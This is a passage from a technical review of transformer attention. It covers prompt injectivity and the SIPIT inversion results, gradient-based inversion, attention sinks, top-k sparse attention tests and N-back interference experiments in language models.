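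The top value, however, can still be recovered even when its weight is small, because the other contributions largely cancel. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Veličković and colleagues found, because the table assumes a new decoder for each length. In a trained network, the later layers stay the same while the output they receive shrinks from 99% of the top value to 28% or less. Real inputs are also harder than this example, since a larger set usually contains more items with scores just below the top.

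Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, looked for a similar loss of selectivity in GPT-2, using text from *War and Peace*. They computed the weighted sum of the tokens with the highest attention weights and measured its distance from each remaining token. Once the selection contained about 6% of the tokens, these distances were statistically indistinguishable from those for a random selection. This suggests that attention separates only a small group of tokens from the rest. But the distances don't show whether a token can be recovered, because a decoder can sometimes recover a token from a sum that isn't close to it.

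These results on spreading assume exact arithmetic, in which every softmax weight is positive, but computers round very small numbers to zero. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses this rounding to build a head that stays perfectly sharp at any length. If the top score leads every other score by at least 256, the other exponentials all round to zero and the top position gets a weight of exactly 1. The head's output then contains nothing from the values at the other positions, so no decoder could recover them from it.

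## Can the whole input be recoverable if lower-ranked positions are lost?

The whole input can be recoverable even if lower-ranked positions are lost, because the two claims rest on different tests. With exact arithmetic, the state at the last position of a prompt almost certainly determines the whole prompt, including tokens at positions with tiny attention weights. But a linear decoder may be unable to recover those tokens, and a little noise can prevent any decoder from recovering them.

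In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues make the strongest case that nothing is lost. They prove that different prompts produce different states in a language model, both before and after training, and they recover prompts exactly from recorded states.

### What the theorem guarantees

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the map from a prompt to the final-layer state at its last position, which the model uses to predict the next token. It covers transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, under four conditions:

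- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Softmax and the common GELU activation qualify, but the ReLU activation has a kink and doesn't.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

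Under these conditions, any two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one over the random starting weights. Exceptions are possible but have probability zero. For example, if two vocabulary entries had exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other would not change the state.

For two prompts, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let h be the squared distance between their last-token states, as a function of the model's weights. Because every component is real-analytic, so is h.
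2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. To rule out the first case, find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ at an earlier position, make one head at the last position attend almost entirely to it and copy its token.
4. The weights that make the prompts collide therefore have no volume, so random starting weights avoid them. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all pairs at once.
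5. A gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't lead to a collision either.

In step 3, the position where the prompts differ is the top-weighted one. The rest of the proof extends the conclusion to almost all other model weights, including those that give this position a millionth of the attention. But it doesn't show that the difference stays as large, so the two states may be too close for a decoder, or the model's own later layers, to tell apart.

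### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. These are the smallest distances in four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
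|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, ran similar tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models and found that raw distances grow with depth largely because the state vectors get longer. After correction for length, the separation stayed roughly the same across layers, so larger distances in deeper layers don't necessarily mean that those layers separate prompts better.

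Randomly chosen prompts usually differ in many tokens, so they are easy to tell apart. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

That number matches the vocabulary of Gemma 3, about 262,000 tokens, if they compared only continuations of the same prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 13 billion pairs. The two prompts in each pair then differ only in their last token, which is the state's own token and which the residual connection preserves. So even the largest test gives little evidence about whether a state retains tokens from other positions.

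A more relevant test would change one token at a low-weight position and measure how far the last state moves. Von Strauss came closer to this test by dividing the distance between two states by the number of tokens that differ between their prompts. For the hardest pairs, this ratio shrank as prompts got longer.

### How SIPIT recovers a prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model and the recorded states of one layer at every position of the prompt. Because the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, the algorithm can work from left to right:

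1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Append a candidate token to the prefix and run the model.
3. Compare the new state at that position with the recorded one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move on to the next position.
4. If they don't match, try another candidate.

Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million. In practice, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first makes the search much shorter. Recovery also works when the recorded states contain some noise, as long as the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states there.

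On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

We can learn little about attention from this success. At each step, SIPIT only has to identify the token at position t, which the residual connection carries into the state at t. Without the output of any attention layer, each state would depend only on its own token and position, and SIPIT could still recover the whole prompt. In the recovery tests by Yu and colleagues, the decoder must instead find another position's token in a single state.

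The theorem concerns the last state alone and implies that the input can, in principle, be recovered exactly from it. But a brute-force search for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt would have about 10⁹⁴ candidates, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the input from that state.

### Where gradient-based inversion fails

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried another way of inverting GPT-2 small, again from the states at every position. Their method replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector and optimises it until the model's state matches the recorded one. It then tests the nearest real tokens in order of distance and keeps the first that reproduces the state. If none does, it keeps the nearest.

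The share of ten-token prompts that the method recovered without an error depended heavily on the settings:

| Text | Optimisation steps | Candidates tested | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | up to 600 | up to 100 | 10% |
| Web pages | up to 600 | up to 100 | 35% |
| Web pages | up to 1,000 | up to 2,000 | 66.9% |
| Web pages | up to 2,000 | up to 10,000 | 97.5% |

Ten thousand candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the best result depends partly on trying many tokens. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran SIPIT on 100 of the web prompts, it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while their own method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

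Most failures involved very common tokens. Of the 542 errors with the third setting, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, and "the", "and" and "of" were among the tokens missed most often. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, the embeddings of these tokens lie close to many others, so a tiny error in the optimised vector leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits rarely caused trouble. SIPIT's perfect score suggests that the states did contain the missed tokens and that the search failed to find them.

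A wrong token also caused errors at later positions, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. These later errors are better evidence about attention than the recovery rates, because a wrong token would leave later positions unaffected if their states didn't depend on earlier tokens. But the errors don't show whether the influence came through top-weighted or lower-ranked positions.

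### Discrete values, noise and longer inputs

The example with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 shows how the theorem and the recovery tests can both be right. A decoder can recover all three values if each is 0 or 1, because the eight possible outputs are different, but not if the values can be any real number.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole models. A transformer is invertible over the token sequences it can receive, though not over arbitrary vectors. This doesn't settle whether anyone can find and run the inverse in practice.

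Allowing a third value shows what "almost surely" means. Suppose the values can be −1, 0 or 1, and A is 0. With weights rounded to 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C, the output is 0.10 both when B is 1 and C is −1 and when B is 0 and C is 1. The scores in the example give weights closer to 0.2005 and 0.0996, so the two outputs actually differ by about 0.0014. The theorem relies on such differences, which can be arbitrarily small.

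Noise obscures small differences before large ones. The table shows the share of values that a decoder reads correctly when the values are again 0 or 1 and normally distributed noise is added to the output. The decoder chooses the nearest of the eight noise-free outputs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attention scores | Standard deviation of the noise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
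| Original | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original | 0.05 | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| Original | 0.10 | 99% | 81% | 60% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 0.01 | 100% | 54% | 50% |

Noise of 0.01 does no harm with the original scores, but with the sharpened scores it makes B and C almost unreadable while leaving A intact.

Longer inputs also bring the outputs closer together. With n positions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones, and all their outputs lie between 0 and 1. The smallest gap between two outputs is therefore at most 1/(2ⁿ − 1), which is about 10⁻³ for 10 positions, 10⁻⁶ for 20 and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 64.

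Real states have many coordinates, so they can hold much more information, but computers store each coordinate with limited precision. A state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must produce the same state. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Most possible prompts are gibberish, so this count doesn't imply that two ordinary documents would ever produce the same state.

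No one seems to have published a refutation of the theorem, but several papers limit its scope. Von Strauss notes that the guarantee doesn't cover training with low-precision updates or explicit clipping of weights or gradients. He found no collisions when he rounded the states to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, which is a milder test because the states keep a higher precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends injectivity from states to the model's next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about finite precision.

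The theorem doesn't apply to the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, because their tokens are lists of real numbers. An input of 64 tokens with four coordinates each contains 256 numbers, while a state in the six-head network contains only 36. No continuous map from 256 real numbers to 36 can be injective, so every state in that network must lose some information about the input. This doesn't establish that it loses the second-ranked token.

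### When a large weight guarantees recovery

A decoder needs the attention weights to read B and C in the example. In a transformer, these weights change with the input and often can't be determined from a head's output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when the number of tokens in a sequence exceeds the number of coordinates in a head's values by more than one, infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output.

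The top-weighted value can be readable without knowing the exact weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) proves this for values whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. If the top position has weight ρ, the others together can move a coordinate of the output by at most 1 − ρ in either direction. The output coordinate is therefore at least ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1 when the top position's coordinate is 1, and at most 1 − ρ when it is 0. These ranges don't overlap when ρ is above 2/3, and the same argument separates 0 from −1.

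A decoder with thresholds at 1/3 and −1/3 therefore recovers the top vector exactly, whatever the other positions contain. The weight of 0.70 in the example is enough because it is just above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, recovery is no longer guaranteed, because a top coordinate of 1 with −1 everywhere else gives the same output as a top coordinate of 0 with 1 everywhere else.

Hayakawa and Sato use the result to build transformers that recognise correctly nested brackets. A feed-forward block applies thresholds to the softmax average to restore the vector from the top-weighted position. The restored vector contains nothing from the lower-ranked positions, so these transformers benefit from filtering them out.

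The same argument extends to m evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, where the top weight must exceed 1 − 1/m (90% for ten values and 99.6% for 256). For continuous values, no weight below 1 guarantees exact recovery.

### Earlier tests of token identity

Before the injectivity theorem, Brunner and colleagues tested whether they could recover each input token from BERT's state at the same position. They fitted a linear map from states to input token embeddings, then picked the token in the same sentence whose embedding was closest to the map's output. At the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The choice was fairly easy because the sequences had only 26 to 92 tokens.

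They also measured how sensitive each state is to small changes in each input token. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token influenced the state more than the position's own token did in 30% of cases. A token can therefore remain easy to identify from a state that is mostly sensitive to other tokens. But the identification test covers only the position's own token, which the residual connection can preserve, so the result doesn't carry over to tokens that arrive through attention.

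### Injectivity before training

The injectivity theorem applies equally to trained and untrained models. Both would almost surely pass a test of only whether the last state determines the prompt, so the result can't show what training added. Von Strauss also followed a small GPT-2 model through training and found no steady change in how well its states separated prompts, after correcting for their length.

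The recovery tests by Yu and colleagues show a change for the top-weighted token because training can alter what a linear decoder can read even when the information stays the same.

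## Do large language models use positions below the top one?

Large language models use positions below the top-weighted one, but how many they need depends on the task. When answering a question requires only a few facts from a long text, models are about as accurate when every head keeps only the 1 to 3% of positions with the highest weights as when it keeps them all. On tasks that involve the whole text, such as finding its most common words, the same kind of restriction lowers accuracy.

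The top-weighted position is often the least informative one. In many heads it is the first token of the text, which receives much of the weight but adds almost nothing to the output. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

### How a sink forms

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head can't give every position a weight near zero. If nothing in the text is relevant, the head can still leave the state almost unchanged by putting its weight on a position whose value is close to zero.

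Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a simple task forces a softmax head to do this. Every sequence starts with a fixed opening token, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the head must output the average of all tokens so far, leaving out the opening one. Everywhere else it must output zero. The proof has three main steps:

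1. The opening token can attend only to itself, so the head's output there is the opening token's own value. The correct output is zero, so this value must be close to zero.
2. At the other non-trigger positions the output must be zero too. If the head gave ordinary tokens a noticeable share of the weight there, their values would also have to be close to zero. They can't rely on cancelling each other, because the same tokens can occur near the start of a sequence, where there are few others to cancel them.
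3. At the trigger, the head must output the average of those same ordinary tokens. If their values were close to zero, different tokens would give nearly the same output, and the answer would be wrong.

The head must therefore put its weight on the opening token. For almost all inputs, that weight approaches 1 at every non-trigger position as the head's worst-case error approaches zero.

This happens because the weights must sum to 1. Ran-Milo also constructs a head that replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to a fixed total. This head solves the task exactly and gives the opening token no weight. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax heads put nearly all their weight on the opening token at positions other than the trigger, while ReLU heads put almost none there and were about as accurate.

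For networks with several layers, the theorem covers stacks of attention layers without residual connections, and it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. The experiments included residual connections. In a network with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no weight on the first token, while other heads had clear sinks.

Real language models contain heads that behave like the ones in this task. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. These examples fit the explanation, but the theorem doesn't show that every sink in a language model exists for this reason.

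*MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) examines the keys and values behind attention sinks in language models. The first token's key points in almost the same direction whatever the token is (cosine similarity above 0.99), and that direction is almost opposite to the average key. Queries lie close to the first token's key, so the first token scores highly on nearly any text. Its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens.

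### Weight and contribution

Because a large weight can multiply a tiny value, the weight alone doesn't measure what a position adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead:

contribution(t, s) = weight(t, s) · |f(x(s))|

where f(x) is the token state after the value and output matrices (V and O) have transformed it.

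Suppose A, B and C again have weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but A is now a sink with a short vector:

| Position | Weight | Transformed vector | Weighted vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 |
| B | 0.20 | (0, 20) | (0, 4) | 4.0 |
| C | 0.10 | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

The output is (1.3, 4.8), and most of it comes from B, the second-ranked position. Giving A all the weight would change the output to (1, 0), which loses nearly all of the original. Keeping only A and B would give about (0.8, 4.4).

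The weight on a sink such as A still matters, because it controls how much the other positions can add to the head's output. If A were removed and the other weights rescaled to sum to 1, the output would change to (2, 16). If A's weight rose to 0.97, the contributions of B and C would shrink to a tenth of their current size.

Earlier work had found that the separator tokens between passages get very large weights, but that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained why by applying their measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter transformed vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the effects of weight and vector length largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

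Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so ranking positions by weight would not reflect this difference in length.

In BERT, the lengths of the vectors a head weights typically vary by about 22% around their average, which is too little for a position with weight 0.20 to contribute more than one with weight 0.70. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times the shortest. The second-ranked position is therefore most likely to contribute much more than the first when the first is a sink or another special token.

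A large contribution doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover the token. If B's vector were (0, 20) for every token, B would dominate the output without providing any information about its token. Contributions can also cancel when they point in opposite directions. The measure shows how strongly a position affects the output, but not how much information it supplies.

### How few positions are enough?

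Top-k attention, like the test by Mudarisov and colleagues, keeps only the k highest-weighted positions in every head. Here, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If the model then performs as well as before, it didn't need the dropped positions at that step.

*Kascade* (2025), a paper on reducing the computation needed to process long inputs, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model matched its full-attention accuracy using only the top 2.5% of positions. In almost all layers and heads, the top 256 tokens held 95% of the attention weight. The exception was the first layer, which spreads its attention much more evenly, so the *Kascade* method lets that layer use all positions.

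*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that performance on most tasks was nearly unchanged when the model could attend to only about 1% of the positions in the text it was given. The model could still attend to every token it had generated.

Results are similar for larger models and longer texts. In *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges*, Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a long-context version of Llama-3-8B on inputs of 128,000 tokens and Qwen3-32B on a separate set of long documents. When they kept only a small share of positions, both models performed about as well as with full attention, and sometimes better.

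They also tested how much it matters which positions a head keeps. Each head could use 2,048 positions, and the researchers varied how many of these belonged to the true top 2,048. Performance improved as that share rose and then levelled off, so the model benefited from the right positions but didn't need all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model designed to attend sparsely, uses a small separate component to choose positions. Xiu and colleagues found that its choices overlapped with the exact top positions by only about 60% on average, but the model still performed well on the same benchmark.

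Training can also adapt a model to fewer positions. Xiu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model with only the top 1% of positions available. It did better under top-k attention than the version fine-tuned with full attention, and its attention became more concentrated on most tasks.

These results show that models can often do without the lowest-ranked 97 to 99% of positions, but they don't show whether the second-ranked position matters. At 128,000 tokens, keeping 1% still leaves 1,280 positions per head, all but one of them below the top. If a head has a strong sink, k = 1 would keep the sink and discard all the content.

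The low-ranked positions that a head drops may also affect the answer indirectly, through the states of the higher-ranked positions it keeps. In the tests of overlap, Xiu and colleagues restricted attention only while the model generated its answer. The model had already read the prompt with full attention, so the state at a kept position could contain information from many positions that the head later dropped.

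### When the answer depends on the whole text

Chen and colleagues found that top-k attention using the exact top positions preserved accuracy when the model had to find a specific item hidden in a long text. But it severely reduced accuracy when the model had to identify common or frequent words, because the evidence for such an answer is spread over many positions.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on synthetic maths problems of about 4,000 tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for problems that need two, four or five operations:

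| Attention | Two operations | Four operations | Five operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 87.4 | 71.4 | 26.8 |
| Top 6% | 78.6 | 62.9 | 20.8 |
| Top 4% | 76.2 | 59.0 | 19.2 |
| Top 2% | 71.5 | 44.0 | 11.3 |
| Weighted sample, about 2% distinct positions | 88.1 | 72.4 | 27.6 |

When attention is limited to the top 2% of positions, accuracy on four-operation problems falls by 27 points. The losses at 8,000 tokens are similar, so a budget that works well for document questions can be too small for a much shorter reasoning problem.

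The method in the last row instead draws positions at random for each query, with probabilities equal to their attention weights, and averages their values. It draws high-weight positions repeatedly, but it can also draw lower-ranked ones. On average, the result equals the full attention output. Top-k attention doesn't guarantee this, because it always leaves out the same low-weight positions.

There can be far more draws than distinct positions drawn. If the top position has weight w, B draws involve at most 1 + B(1 − w) distinct positions on average. With 1,000 draws and a top weight of 0.99, that is at most 11. The method therefore needs little computation once the weights are known, but computing the exact weights first removes much of this advantage. Chen and colleagues built a faster approximation, which beat exact top-k attention by up to 3 points on common words and up to 8 on frequent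 words.

An example shows why sampling can work where top-k fails. Suppose a head gives 1,000 positions almost equal weights, and 600 have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. The output is 0.6. Removing any one position changes it by at most about 0.0006, so no single position seems to matter. But if the head keeps only the top 20 positions and their ranks are unrelated to their values, the output is typically off by about 0.11. If positions with a value of 1 have slightly higher scores, all 20 may have a value of 1, which would make the output 1.

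The head's output depends on the lower-ranked positions together, but very little on any one of them. Each position's value explains only about a thousandth of the output's variance, so a linear decoder would fail to recover it. Poor recovery of a lower-ranked token therefore doesn't show that the token is unused.

Later work confirms that the task matters. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) tested sparse attention on nine long-context tasks with models from 4 to 72 billion parameters and inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It compared two main ways of restricting attention while a model reads its prompt, and neither worked well on every task. On longer inputs, models could work with a smaller share of positions. These methods estimate which positions matter instead of finding the exact top k, so some of their errors may come from poor estimates.

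How concentrated attention looks also depends on the measurement. Chen and colleagues found layers in which the top 20% of tokens held only 70 to 80% of the weight. *Kascade* reports far more concentrated attention, with 95% of the weight in 256 tokens. Differences in text, context length or treatment of the sink could explain the gap. For example, if a sink has 80% of the weight, the next 255 tokens need only another 15% to reach 95%, which is just three-quarters of the weight that goes to actual content.

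### What rescaling does to a top-k test

Rescaling can change the output even if the dropped content was unimportant, and sinks make this worse. Suppose a sink has 80% of the weight, and top-k attention keeps the sink and other positions with a combined 10%. After rescaling, the sink has 89% and the other positions have 11%, down from the 20% that all the content had before. Because the sink's value is close to zero, the output shrinks by nearly half.

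A lower score under top-k attention could therefore come from missing content, a weaker output, or both. Weighted sampling keeps the sink's weight at 80% on average, so part of its advantage may come from preserving the strength of the output. A fairer test would fix the sink's weight at 80% and rescale the weights of the other kept positions to total 20%.

Because of rescaling, the most important individual positions also may not form the best set to keep. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, gives an example of four positions with weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and values 4, −2, 1 and 2.7. The full output is 2.15. If importance is the change in the model's prediction when one position is removed, positions 4 and 1 rank highest and position 3 ranks lowest. But keeping 4 and 3 gives an output of 2.21, which is closer to the full output than the 3.07 from keeping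 4 and 1.

Position 1 seems important because its value is far from the average. Once position 2 is removed, no other value balances it. Ranking by weight wouldn't decide between positions 1 and 3 either, because their weights are equal.

In trained models too, a position's effect on its own doesn't reliably show how much it matters alongside others. Mirzanejad took pools of 24 positions from attention heads in SmolLM2, Gemma and Qwen and compared the four individually most important positions with every possible set of four. In 164 of 180 cases, some other set reduced the error in the model's predictions by at least 10%. These reductions are relative, so some may be too small to affect an answer.

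### Competing letters in a memory task

Top-k tests remove positions altogether. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, instead tested whether content at other positions interferes with a model's ability to find a target. In the N-back task, the model reads a list of letters and must decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Models often say "match" for a lure, a letter whose earlier appearance was one place too early or too late.

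Competing positions may dilute the target's attention weight, or attention may find the target but the letters at other positions corrupt the decision. Gong tested both explanations on 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and found little support for dilution.

When models missed a true match, the heads that mattered most for the task usually still attended to the target. They gave it less weight than a neighbouring item in only 16% of misses at N = 2 and 7% at N = 3. This comparison includes only the target and its immediate neighbours, so the target was not necessarily the top-weighted position in the whole text. When models mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring item outweighed the target in more than 90% of cases, as expected if the heads attend to the current letter wherever it appeared.

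Gong then changed the models' internal states and attention weights. The table shows the median effect on d′, which measures how well a model separates matches from non-matches (0 is chance). The unmodified models had a median d′ of 2.57 at N = 1 and 0.91 at N = 4. The changes cover N = 2 to 4.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Remove half of the letter information at non-target items | +0.60 |
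| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter | −1.54 |
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |

Removing part of the competing letters' identity improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The models' answers therefore depended on content at non-target positions, and this dependence hurt their performance.

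This result shows that other positions matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lower-ranked ones. The intervention weakened the competing letters in every layer, including in heads where one of them might have been top-weighted.

The effects of sharpening give more direct evidence about rank. When Gong changed the sharpness of every head at once, flattening worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in only two. Sharpening should have helped much more if the weight on lower-ranked positions were only noise, so some of that weight seems to be useful, even in a task with a single target.

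Dilution may matter in small networks trained only on the N-back task. Networks with a single attention layer and no residual connection performed worse as N rose. Replacing softmax with sigmoid or top-k attention reduced the decline, so competition for weight may be part of the cause. But sharpening the softmax heads after training worsened performance at N = 1 to 5, because these networks used the weight on positions below the top one to compute the answer. Adding a second layer and a residual connection removed the decline when the network had a suitable positional encoding.

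### From readable to used

In the same experiment, the models made little use of information that a probe could easily read from their states, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses what the probe finds. At N = 2, a linear probe could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, with a score of 1.00 where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own answers scored 0.63. The probe even identified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

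Removing the information, as in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tests whether the model uses it. The table above includes this kind of test, with random directions as a control. Without that control, a change in performance could be due to the intervention damaging the states rather than to the loss of the information.

Another method replaces information instead of removing it. Gong ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, which changed the correct answer. Gong then copied one head's output from the first run into the second to measure how much of the first answer that head could restore. At N = 2, the most important head alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

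A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a model may carry the same information in several places. Replacing the outputs of ten important heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gong takes this as a sign that larger models spread the task over more heads. The small effect in the Qwen model therefore doesn't mean that it didn't use the information from those ten heads.

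A model can also use information before it becomes hard for a probe to recover. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports a loss of token identity, which may occur because the model has already combined the tokens of a name such as "Star Wars" into a representation of the whole name.

In the N-back results, information about where a matching letter appeared was also easiest to read in the middle layers and became harder to read towards the output. A probe on the last layer alone would have underestimated what the model had computed. Intervening in the middle layers could test whether later computation depends on that information.

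### What sinks would do to a recovery test

None of these experiments tests recovery of the second-ranked position against an untrained baseline, and it's unclear whether anyone has run such a test on a large language model. The N-back probes and the token-erasure classifiers come closest, but their targets are set by place in the text rather than by attention rank.

The test would give misleading results if it didn't account for attention sinks. In a trained model, the top-weighted position would often hold the same opening token, which a decoder could recover by always guessing that token. In an untrained model, attention is nearly even and the top-weighted token would vary. Training would therefore seem to improve recovery greatly, even if the head's output carried no information about the text.

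If the opening token acts as a sink and ranks first, the second-ranked position would often be the first one with any content. Its recovery might improve with training, but that would not necessarily contradict the ratios near 1 that Yu and colleagues found in small networks. Those networks had no opening token to act as a sink, so the better comparison would be with their top-weighted position. Removing the sink before ranking the positions would make the two tests more comparable, and ranking by contribution instead of weight would show whether a different order changes the result.
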